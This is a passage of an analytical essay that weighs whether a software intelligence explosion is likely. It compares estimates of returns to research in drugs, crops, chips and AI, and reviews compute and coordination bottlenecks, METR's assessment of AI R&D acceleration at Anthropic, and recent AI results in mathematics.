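After weighing these problems, Ho considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than he did before, though he doesn't rule it out. He gives about a 15 percent chance to software improving 100,000-fold in a year. Several of the corrections could change r by a factor of two or more, enough to move most of the central estimates across the threshold of 1. The published ranges cover uncertainty within the model but leave out most of these problems, so the range for language models is weaker evidence for an r above 1 than it appears.

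### An estimate from October 2026

Tadepalli avoids one of the mismatches by estimating running efficiency. His main source is other researchers' estimate of the compute needed to reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They inferred the compute from the prices of models that anyone can download, after removing the effect of better hardware. Efficiency rose about 3.2-fold a year by this measure. Because the estimate covers few models and a short period, Tadepalli combined it with three estimates of training efficiency, which lowered the figure to about 2.5-fold.

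Staff at the leading AI companies grew almost as fast, about 2.4-fold a year. That gives an r of 1.07, with a 95 percent range of 0.45 to 2.52. The GPQA figure alone would have given 1.36. Staff are the only input in both estimates, so including the compute used for experiments would probably lower them.

Tadepalli's other condition, that AI takes over the remaining human tasks fast enough, looks easier to meet. He uses data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, on the length of tasks that AI completes with a 50 percent success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of that growth to software. He estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the research work that only people could do before. For this condition, he estimates a return of 3.45, with a range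 of 0.60 to 8.22, and the threshold is again 1.

Tadepalli then drew random values for all the inputs from plausible ranges, 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the data are noisy and describe past AI development. The result depends most on how fast efficiency is improving. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress met both conditions, compared with 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

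### Software beside chips and the whole economy

When growth is steady, research effort has to rise by a factor of 2^(1/r) each time the technology doubles.

| Field | What doubles | r | Research effort needed for each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Transistors on a chip | 5 | 1.15 times |
| Language models | Training efficiency | 1.89 | 1.4 times |
| AI models | Running efficiency | 1.07 | 1.9 times |
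| Chess | Running efficiency | 0.83 | 2.3 times |
| US economy | Total factor productivity | 0.25–0.32 | 9 to 16 times |

Eth and Davidson cite similar values for computing power per dollar, about 7 over the long run and 5 for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022. They think these values may be too high, because experience and larger volumes also made factories cheaper to run, without any research.

The values for chips and the economy can't be compared with the threshold of 1, because neither measures the supply of research labour. For chess, r depends strongly on how many Elo points count as a doubling. It would be about 1.65 if 50 points counted as a doubling instead of 99, and 0.41 if 198 points did. The 99-point unit suits the feedback loop because it corresponds to halving the computing time.

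The symbol r can be confusing because Ord uses it for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, which also has a threshold of 1 but would be 0.92 for chess.

Running efficiency is the closest match to research labour, and both estimates that use it are near 1.

### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill think that researchers have already got most of what they can from the existing data. They propose experiments on the points that matter most:

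- To learn how much progress comes from better data, researchers could vary the training data and the algorithms separately.
- To learn how much progress depends on compute, a company could give its researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they improve the software.
- To learn whether small experiments are a good guide, researchers could test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones.

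In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho also suggests repeating the transformer comparison with far more compute and measuring progress in the stages after the main training run. Only a few companies could afford the largest of these tests, because checking a method at the scale of the best models takes as much compute as training one.

Experiments with human researchers may not settle what happens once AI does all the work. The production function has no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, and no experiment today can put millions of them on the same problem. Even if people with small compute budgets made little progress, better AI researchers might still find methods that people had missed, and Ho admits he can't rule this out. r may also change. Eth and Davidson expect it to fall to zero eventually, since there is a limit to what a fixed set of computers can do, but nobody knows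 how far the first fully automated systems would be from that limit.

The compute experiment would probably be the most informative. If researchers with a tenth of the usual compute improved the software almost as fast as their colleagues, there would be much less reason to halve r for fixed hardware, as Eth and Davidson do. If their progress nearly stopped, even an r of 2 estimated from years when compute was growing would be weak evidence for an explosion without that growth.

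## Judging what carries over from drugs and crops to AI research

Research on drugs and crops became less productive for several reasons, and AI research shares only some of them. The most important similarity is that AI research depends on experiments that need a lot of compute, and faster researchers can't easily speed these up, just as they can't easily speed up clinical trials. The biggest difference is that a lab can make copies of an AI that does research, whereas drug companies and seed breeders had to hire people.

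People who expect fast progress often make the comparison too. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite agriculture and drug development as evidence of diminishing returns. The group includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They list three other frictions: limited compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and slow processes such as training runs. They think automated research could overcome all four, but call the evidence preliminary and mixed.

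### The causes of decline, one by one

AI researchers have already used up some easy gains. Tadepalli's examples are removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. Some improvements also have a ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if a program uses half of what a chip can do, better code can at most double its speed. Easy ideas could run out faster if hardware stays fixed, according to Eth and Davidson, because each new scale of computer used to bring a fresh set of them.

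This cause clearly carries over, but the rate of decline seen in drugs or corn does not. Estimates of r for software already reflect the exhaustion of ideas so far, and they are near 1 or above. Eth and Davidson also doubt that the first fully automated systems will be close to the limit. Training them will probably take orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain performs by adulthood, which suggests a lot of room for improvement.

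**Competition from good existing products.** A pill that is 1 percent better than a cheap generic would hardly sell. By contrast, Whitfill and Wu mention that AlphaEvolve, an AI agent at Google DeepMind, found improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1 percent, and a lab can use a saving like that in every later training run. The strongest argument that AI has a similar problem is that if customers are happy with older or free models, better ones earn less, and companies can afford fewer chips. But that would slow hardware growth, which a software intelligence explosion doesn't need.

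**Regulation.** No agency has to approve an algorithm before a lab uses it in its own research, and Chan and colleagues say that current reporting rules don't adequately cover such internal use. But drug regulation grew in response to disasters, and very fast AI progress could provoke a similar reaction. Eth and Davidson suggest that companies commit to staying below a set pace, such as five times the recent rate of software progress, unless they have specific safeguards. They also imagine governments tightening and loosening the rules as they did with COVID lockdowns. Regulation could slow AI research more than anything else, or hardly at all. The outcome depends on political choices, so the history of drug approvals is a poor guide.

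**Overspending.** AI companies are investing more, as a share of the American economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined, according to Chan and colleagues. Some of that money is very likely wasted. If waste has grown faster than useful work, research effort has grown more slowly than budgets, and the true r is higher than the estimates. But labs are short of compute, which gives them a reason to use it carefully. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert makes this point in *State of play of AI progress*, a 2025 Interconnects essay on the "brakes" on an intelligence explosion. He doubts that labs would give automated researchers unrestricted use of billions of dollars' worth of compute.

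**Tools may speed up the wrong step.** Chemists became hundreds of times faster at making molecules while trials stayed slow. Similarly, coding could speed up while other steps in AI research stay slow. At Anthropic, the share of approved code written by AI rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. Cunningham and colleagues expect such uneven help to produce "growth spurts". Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55. The spurt eventually ends because even making the process infinitely efficient would cut the total only to 50.

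The counterpart in AI research is strong today but may not last, because most of the remaining steps also happen on computers, whereas better chemistry could never replace the patients in a drug trial. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent to 26 percent between March and August 2026.

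Drug companies also suffered because their laboratory tests were poor at predicting what would work in patients. AI researchers have to use small experiments to predict what will work in large models, and these experiments can predict very well. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But it is easier to predict how a known design will perform at a larger scale than whether a new design will still be better there. Public benchmarks are less reliable because, according to Lambert, labs treat them as training goals and pay for data that looks practically identical to the test questions.

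Crop breeders spend some of their effort keeping past gains, because they have to replace varieties when pests adapt to them. Whitfill and Wu suggest in a footnote that AI labs may also lose some of their earlier progress as they train larger models, since algorithms that suited GPT-2 might be bad for GPT-4. But that loss should stop if training compute stops growing, whereas pests keep evolving. Lambert describes a more persistent kind of maintenance, the constant retraining that an AI system acting in the real world needs to keep up with changes around it. This probably matters more for robots and commercial products than for AI that does research inside a lab.

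### Experiments that need compute

An AI lab often has to train a model to find out whether a method works, just as a drug company has to test a drug on patients. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 about 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments and 10 percent to the final training of released models. If AI multiplied the number of researchers but not the number of chips, many researchers might have no chips to run their experiments on.

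The time an experiment takes is less of an obstacle in AI than in medicine. Large training runs can take three months or more. But Eth and Davidson point out that if algorithms become 30 times as efficient, a lab can cut its training runs to a third of their length and still put ten times as much effective compute into each. A drug that patients have to take for a year still needs a trial of at least a year.

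How much a shortage of compute matters depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and enough extra researchers can make up for a lack of chips. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input sets a ceiling. Economists often use this formula:

research effort = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

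The table holds compute at 1 and increases only labour.

| Research labour | Research effort if σ = 2 | Research effort if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 30 | 1.98 |
| 10,000 | 2,550 | 2.00 |

If σ is 2, multiplying labour by ten thousand multiplies effort by about 2,550, but if σ is 0.5, no increase in labour can double effort.

A ceiling on research effort changes the threshold for acceleration. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is above 1, the usual condition applies, that λ is larger than β. If σ is below 1, progress can accelerate without limit only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. If σ is exactly 1, there is no ceiling, but labour counts only in proportion to its weight, so with a weight of one-third, r has to be above 3.

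Estimates from other industries suggest a low limit on how much AI labour alone could speed up software progress. Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) reports a range that corresponds to σ between about 0.45 and 0.87. With equal weights, unlimited AI labour could then speed up progress by a factor of between 2 and 100. Epoch AI has used an estimate of 0.7 from American manufacturing, which implies a factor of about six.

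Davidson gives several reasons not to apply these numbers to AI. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, but an intelligence explosion would raise it by orders of magnitude. They also describe the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones. A lab could also design better experiments, stop failing ones early, or work on improvements that need little compute. He thinks σ is probably between 0.83 and 1, so the maximum speed would be at least 32 times today's.

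Davidson argues that compute bottlenecks in that range are unlikely to block an explosion in its early stages. This may be too optimistic, because under his own formula a thousand times the labour makes research 32 times as fast if σ is 1 but only about 10 times as fast if σ is 0.83. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software progress alone raises effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year.

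Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ for AI labs directly. Suppose compute becomes half as expensive relative to staff. If a lab responds by more than doubling its compute per employee, the two inputs look like substitutes. If it increases compute by less than that, they look like complements. Whitfill and Wu had 27 annual observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and tried two versions of the model:

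- **Compute as the input.** The estimate of σ is 2.58, so researchers and compute are good substitutes.
- **Near-frontier experiments as the input.** This version counts how many experiments a lab could run at close to the size of its largest models. The estimate is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

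The two versions disagree because they use different prices. One uses the price of a unit of computation, which fell sharply relative to wages. Labs bought so much more computation that its share of their spending rose, so they seemed to be replacing people with compute. The other uses the price of one near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages because the largest models grew so fast. By this measure, labs spent more on compute because they couldn't do without the experiments.

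The data aren't good enough to choose between these readings. The compute version has the better data, but if it were right, accounting for the size of the largest models shouldn't have changed the result. The experiment version roughly assumes that every lab's research compute was always one-third of its training compute, a ratio Whitfill and Wu took from a 2024 news report about OpenAI. An estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues for the same company and year implies that research compute was nine times training compute, perhaps partly because it defines experiments differently. σ wouldn't be affected if the assumed ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, but it would be if the true ratio changed over time.

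Davidson has a good reply to the second version. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments. If such experiments were essential, progress in algorithms should have slowed, and he says it didn't. His argument counts strongly against a σ near zero, but doesn't show that σ is above 1. Compute could also be a bottleneck because some innovations help only at large scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the evidence for this second bottleneck shaky and says automated researchers might overcome the bottleneck anyway.

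### Limits on how many researchers can work at once

Even with unlimited chips, a lab might not be able to use millions of AI researchers. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a report for Epoch AI, Trammell (2026) notes that a company can double its output by building a second identical factory, but gains almost nothing from a second research team that makes the same discovery as the first. Trammell also imagines a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of finding, making and testing improvements.

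The standard production function has no such limit, so with enough researchers progress can reach any speed. In Trammell's model, research effort equals the research inputs available or the amount that current *parallelization technology* can use, whichever is smaller. This technology includes simulators that let engineers test many changes at once and the software Anthropic uses to coordinate teams of AI agents.

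In this model, an explosion on fixed inputs still requires an r above 1, but it also requires the number of researchers who can usefully work at once to grow fast enough. The table shows a simplified version in which λ is 1 and β is 0.5, so r is 2. In this version, the number of AI researchers doubles each time the software doubles, and the limit on useful researchers has already been reached.

| Rise in the number of useful researchers per software doubling | Growth rate after the doubling |
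|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.41 times |
| 1.6 times | 1.13 times |
| 1.41 times | Unchanged |
| No rise | 0.71 times |

In general, the number has to rise by more than a factor of 2^(1/r) with each doubling. At Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 for r, the factor is 1.91, so coordination would have to improve almost as fast as the workforce grows. With an r of 2, coordination could lag further behind workforce growth.

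Trammell thinks automated researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with everything the others have learned, and they can share code and results without years of training. He expects this to raise the limit once, perhaps by a lot, but not to remove it. But copies of the same model have similar biases. In his example, Einstein and Bohr together may have moved quantum mechanics forward faster than 100 copies of Einstein would have. He expects later AI systems to be more varied.

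Nobody has measured how fast the limit rises. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and seeing when additional agents stop helping. The drug and crop records can't be used to measure this if, as he thinks, a shortage of researchers usually held progress back more than the difficulty of coordinating them did.

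### Researchers that can be copied and improved

Research on corn seed grew by about 7.8 percent a year, which is fast for a human workforce but still takes about nine years to double it. Chan and colleagues calculate that after full automation, even the current pace of efficiency gains would expand the AI workforce 100-fold "over months or years". They say the same expansion took the American research workforce seven decades. Bloom and colleagues put the American increase at 23-fold over a similar period, which would make the contrast even larger.

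At the current pace, a 100-fold expansion seems more likely to take years than months. It would take five years if efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year, as Tadepalli estimates, or two years if it improves tenfold a year, as Ho estimates. It would take only months if progress had already sped up.

There would also be a large jump in research labor at the start. The compute that trains a leading model can afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and Eth and Davidson expect the number to reach many millions within a few years. But they add that the first systems to match human experts may need to think for thousands of seconds to do one second of an expert's work, in which case ten million copies would do only as much as a few thousand people.

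AIs that do research can also become more capable, and every copy gets the new ability immediately. Human researchers improve far more slowly. Davidson cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how fast AI would progress if everyone in the field were as good as the best person at a leading lab instead of the median one. Their median guess was six times as fast. The sample is tiny and the answers are guesses, but they concern something the drug and crop records don't cover, because the measure of effort in those records counts a better researcher as more than one ordinary researcher.

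The speed of this growth is the best reason not to extrapolate from drugs and crops to AI, but it isn't only a reason to expect acceleration. Nobody has seen what happens when a field's research labour grows 100-fold within a few years. Sudden growth probably causes more duplicated work, so estimates of λ from historical data may be too high for AI.

### If growth is the bottleneck

Drugs and crops also raise the question of what happens to ideas after researchers find them. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, concludes from Fort and colleagues' patent data that ideas are not the bottleneck, and that trends affecting all companies are holding growth back. Possible causes include the slower spread of ideas from leading companies to the rest, slower growth in the labour force, and large companies' use of political connections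 against competitors. Millions of AI "geniuses" might therefore not bring a productivity boom.

The 2026 patent data are more mixed than that, but if EIG is right, the historical record would give less reason to expect AI research to slow down, because falling growth per researcher would not mean that ideas had become scarce. A lab can use a better algorithm without waiting for other companies to adopt it.

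The same argument makes it less likely that rapid AI progress would quickly transform the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve AI from the broad ones that the rest of the economy needs. In their model, the narrow abilities can accelerate without a similar acceleration in the broad ones or in economic output. Chan and colleagues also accept that even superhuman AI might not greatly speed up technological progress, because scientific experiments (such as trials of new drugs), supply chains and regulatory compliance all take time.

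Slow growth could still limit funding for AI research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which higher output pays for more research. In its simulation, automating all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity, meaning infinite growth, within six years. If ideas spread as slowly as EIG suggests, this funding would grow more slowly too. But a single AI company may not have to wait for the whole economy to grow, because it can buy chips with its own revenue.

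### The sceptics' case and the replies

To infer from the history of drugs and crops that self-improving AI will slow down, one has to accept four premises: that research productivity fell, that it fell because ideas got harder to find, that AI research is similar, and that added AI labour won't make up for the fall.

Few people in this debate dispute that research productivity fell. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* uses Bloom and colleagues' results against forecasts of explosive economic growth, arguing that those forecasts follow almost automatically from assuming that more AI workers and machines bring increasing returns. This is a fair challenge to any model that leaves out diminishing returns, but the models behind r include them, and Thorstad acknowledges that many arguments for a singularity do too.

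Thorstad says research productivity fell because good ideas became harder to find, not because researchers became lazy, poorly educated or overpaid. His drug example supports this less well than his chip and corn examples do, because Scannell and colleagues, whose data he uses, put more weight on other causes. His argument that AI researchers would also run out of easy discoveries is stronger.

The sceptics add most on the question of whether AI research resembles drug and crop research. Thorstad points out that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33 million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. The best reply is that the feedback loop needs research labour, not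 intelligence on some absolute scale. That reply works only if extra copies of an AI researcher are useful, so it doesn't answer Tadepalli's or Trammell's concerns.

Lambert wrote his essay in response to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research becomes up to 100 times as fast within a few years. He argues that AI is good at trial and error when it has a narrow, measurable goal, but that AI research is much messier. Researchers look through data, develop intuitions and gamble on large training runs. In one of his projects, a small set of artificial examples meant to teach a model to follow instructions unexpectedly improved its mathematics. He says nobody could have found that by optimizing a score. He also thinks progress gets harder as AI products combine more parts, such as search, memory and tools for running code.

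One of his arguments is out of date. In 2025 he could ask why AI had made no discoveries despite having all of human knowledge, but in 2026 AI systems solved many famous open problems in mathematics. This weakens his distinction between clear and messy goals less than it may seem, because a computer can check a mathematical proof quickly and with certainty. Chan and colleagues reply that AI research also offers fast feedback, since agents can test a change and see whether it speeds up their own progress. That is true of making code faster, but much less true of deciding which large training run to risk compute on.

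Lambert regards data as the main driver of better algorithms and expects AI to have trouble supplying it. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that AI would first become superhuman at AI research and then invent ways of learning that need much less data. This is a reasonable answer to the worry that AI will lack examples from other kinds of work, but a weaker answer to Lambert, because it assumes that AI can become superhuman at AI research with the data available, which he doubts.

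Whether added labour can make up for the fall depends on how much acceleration is claimed. Thorstad disputes claims of extreme growth, such as a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. He says such extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and that fast early progress doesn't show that the pace will last. But he allows that diminishing returns may not severely threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge.

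Some defenders now forecast something much closer to that. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden give about a 60 percent chance that an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and only about a 20 percent chance that it would fit in more than ten years' worth. Someone could accept most of Thorstad's argument and still find the smaller acceleration plausible. It could also be dangerous, because the AI systems would already be able to do AI research by themselves.

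Thorstad's other main objection is that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process. In Davidson and colleagues' model, bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. That is a demanding condition, and Chan and colleagues admit that we lack data on which tasks will stay difficult to automate.

Lambert suggests watching the share of compute that companies spend on research. If spending more compute on research set off rapid progress, companies would prioritize it over serving customers, so a falling share would count against an explosion. This evidence would be imperfect, because companies also need paying customers to afford more chips. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much compute labs use to run AI systems that do research.

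### A checklist for historical comparisons

These questions apply to any claim that the history of drugs, crops or another field predicts what will happen in AI:

1. **What are the units?** A claim that depends on counting percentage growth rather than, say, transistors added needs a reason for that choice.
2. **How much of the decline came from the research itself?** Stricter regulators and cheap generics don't make ideas scarcer.
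3. **Did the technology do its own research?** Corn doesn't breed corn, so its record contains the growing difficulty but not the feedback.
4. **How fast did the research workforce grow?** A few percent a year tells us little about a workforce that grows 100-fold in a few years, whether one expects it to succeed or to get in its own way.
5. **Which inputs grew in the past but would stay fixed in the forecast?** For AI software, the most important one is compute for experiments.
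6. **How much acceleration is the claim about?** Evidence against a millionfold increase in intelligence may not be evidence against three years of progress in one.
7. **Is the claim about AI research or the whole economy?** Slow adoption by other companies could hold back economic growth while AI research speeds up.

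## Checking the forecast against the recorded pace of AI progress

AI systems already do part of the research at leading labs, so there is now a short record to compare with the forecasts. That record can be evidence for or against a slowdown only if it covers how fast AI improved, how much research effort went into improving it, and how much of that effort came from AI, all over the same period.

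The pace of AI progress alone doesn't show whether research productivity is rising or falling. If a lab's models improve twice as fast as before but the lab uses three times as much research effort, its research productivity has fallen by a third (2 ÷ 3 = 0.67).

AI's share of the work matters because a lab can also speed up progress by hiring people and adding chips, as chip makers did for decades. If progress speeds up as AI does more of the work, while staff and compute keep growing at their old rates, AI labour is probably more than making up for the added difficulty. If AI does more of the work and progress doesn't speed up, the added difficulty is offsetting the extra labour, as the sceptics expect.

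### METR's measurements at Anthropic

The most detailed record so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). For eleven weeks, a small METR team examined Anthropic's internal data, including training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents and the test scores of unreleased models. It also interviewed about 15 employees. Before the assessment, METR thought a marked acceleration was unlikely because, with diminishing returns, some other input would have to grow remarkably fast to cause one.

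Most of the team now believes Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8.

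That range understates the uncertainty. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the result runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

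METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. If so, software progress may have sped up by more than the headline figure. Suppose compute and software each contributed half of the index's growth before October 2025. If compute still contributes the same amount, a doubling of total growth means software's contribution has tripled, from 0.5 to 1.5 times the earlier total.

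METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, the pace without AI's contribution would be 1.2, so AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, and Anthropic's staff said that AI had mostly assisted people and had so far done little fully autonomous research.

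Employees' own estimates are much higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls and interviews, users of the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive on average. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. If they were accurate, they would count against forecasts of an explosion, because a roughly 12-fold gain in labour would have only doubled the pace of progress. Most of the extra labour would have been spent duplicating effort, waiting for compute, or doing tasks that weren't holding progress back.

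Another estimate starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done, though others at METR disagree. In one simple model, research output depends equally on code and on other work, so eight times the code raises output by a factor of 2.8 (the square root of 8). This holds only if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, so the gain is smaller if AI writes longer programs for the same job.

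Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could accelerate other developers. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it is hard to say exactly how much.

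The redactions matter most for bottlenecks. METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments would stop further progress in the next 12 months. This bears on the dispute over whether extra researchers can make up for scarce chips, but METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the review and isn't confident in its current one.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI plausibly caused the increase. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from the public version of METR's findings that the company has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment. On November 10, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met the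 threshold, based on what it expects from future models rather than what it had observed.

### Whether a productivity ratio can be computed

Nobody outside Anthropic can compute its research productivity ratio properly. METR saw the company's headcount and compute, but no complete series for its research effort over these two years is public. Rough substitutes at least show which way the ratio has probably moved.

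Tadepalli estimated that staff at the leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. The midpoint of METR's baseline period is around January 2025, and the midpoint of the following year is April 2026, about 15 months later. If Anthropic's research staff grew at the industry's rate, it roughly tripled between those dates.

Research funding has probably grown faster. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Revenue helps pay for research, but it isn't the same as research spending. The table assumes that the speed of progress doubled.

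| Assumed research effort | Rise between the two midpoints | Change in research productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, growing at the industry's rate | 3.1-fold | Fell by about 35% |
| The same staff, each doing twice as much with AI | 6.2-fold | Fell by about 68% |
| Spending, if it grew as fast as revenue | 8.6-fold | Fell by about 77% |

Under all three assumptions, research productivity fell while progress accelerated, but the size of the fall is very uncertain. The staff-based measure of productivity barely fell if progress tripled in speed, but it fell by more than half if progress sped up only 1.3-fold.

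The record from Anthropic somewhat supports Thorstad's historical premise, since each step of progress still seems to take more research than the last. But the calculation measures progress in index points, and nobody knows how much research labour a point adds.

We also can't tell from the record whether r, the returns to research, is above its threshold of 1. Extra research labour speeds up progress at first whether r is above or below 1, so one year of faster progress at Anthropic, with staff and compute still growing, is consistent with both.

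### Costs, capabilities and messy work

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year, halving roughly every three months. In one of its examples, the cost fell much faster. Scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost four hundredths of a cent, a 750-fold drop.

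With staff growing 2.4-fold a year, a 13-fold fall in price would imply an r of nearly 3, well above most historical estimates for software. But part of the fall again comes from cheaper chips and thinner margins, which wouldn't help a lab with a fixed stock of computers. Making an existing ability cheaper is also easier than creating a new one.

Epoch AI's capabilities index tracks new abilities better. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which was ahead of that trend and five points above the previous record, or about four months of progress at the old rate. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it within days.

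Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted straight and curved trends to four measures of capability and tested which better predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models. The first of these models came out in 2024, before AI did much of the labs' research, so this acceleration came more from a new method than from AI labour.

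It is difficult to tell a one-time jump from a faster trend by looking only at released models. thezvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone doing so could see a single step up with Anthropic's Mythos model and otherwise no change in pace. Anthropic's unreleased models make that reading hard to defend, but outsiders can't test them.

Benchmarks mostly consist of tasks with answers that are easy to check. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work, which are closer to ordinary research, and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent of that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although the two score about the same on the index. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre.

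Epoch AI found the weaknesses that Lambert would predict. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* reports a similar problem in programming, where maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's automatic tests.

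This is good evidence that progress on the index overstates progress towards full automation, at least for now. It is weaker evidence about the speed of progress, because Epoch AI would have to repeat the test on later models to show whether they are improving more slowly at messy work than on benchmarks.

### Mathematics, an old field with new researchers

Mathematics allows a test that drugs and crops could not, because AI labour arrived suddenly in a field where people had worked on the same problems for decades. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a LessWrong post by djbinder, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and counts how many of the top 100 have been resolved. Thirty-two were resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results, which is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four.

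Djbinder found no evidence that AI mostly finds counterexamples, which can sometimes be found by searching through enough cases. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results over the past decade.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with the strong version of Thorstad's fishing pond analogy, in which the remaining ideas are harder for any researcher to find. AI, a different kind of researcher, could solve many of the problems that people had failed to solve. If someone had measured a steep decline in research productivity in mathematics up to 2025, it would have been a poor guide to progress in 2026.

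But some problems may be easy for AI even though they are hard for people. A new kind of researcher would probably solve many problems quickly, then slow down once only those that are hard for it too are left. Djbinder's list could show this within a year or so, if the number of problems solved drops sharply even as the models improve. Mathematics is also unusually favourable to AI, since a proof needs no clinical trial or large training run.

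The count also leaves out how much computing power the results took. In October 2026, OpenAI posted solutions or progress on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given its model. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* reports that a solution took computing power equivalent to about three hours of reasoning with the company's public models, but that OpenAI hasn't said which problems the model failed to solve. If every failed attempt had also used three hours, the total would be about 32 hours for each problem with a result, which is still far less than a mathematician's career.

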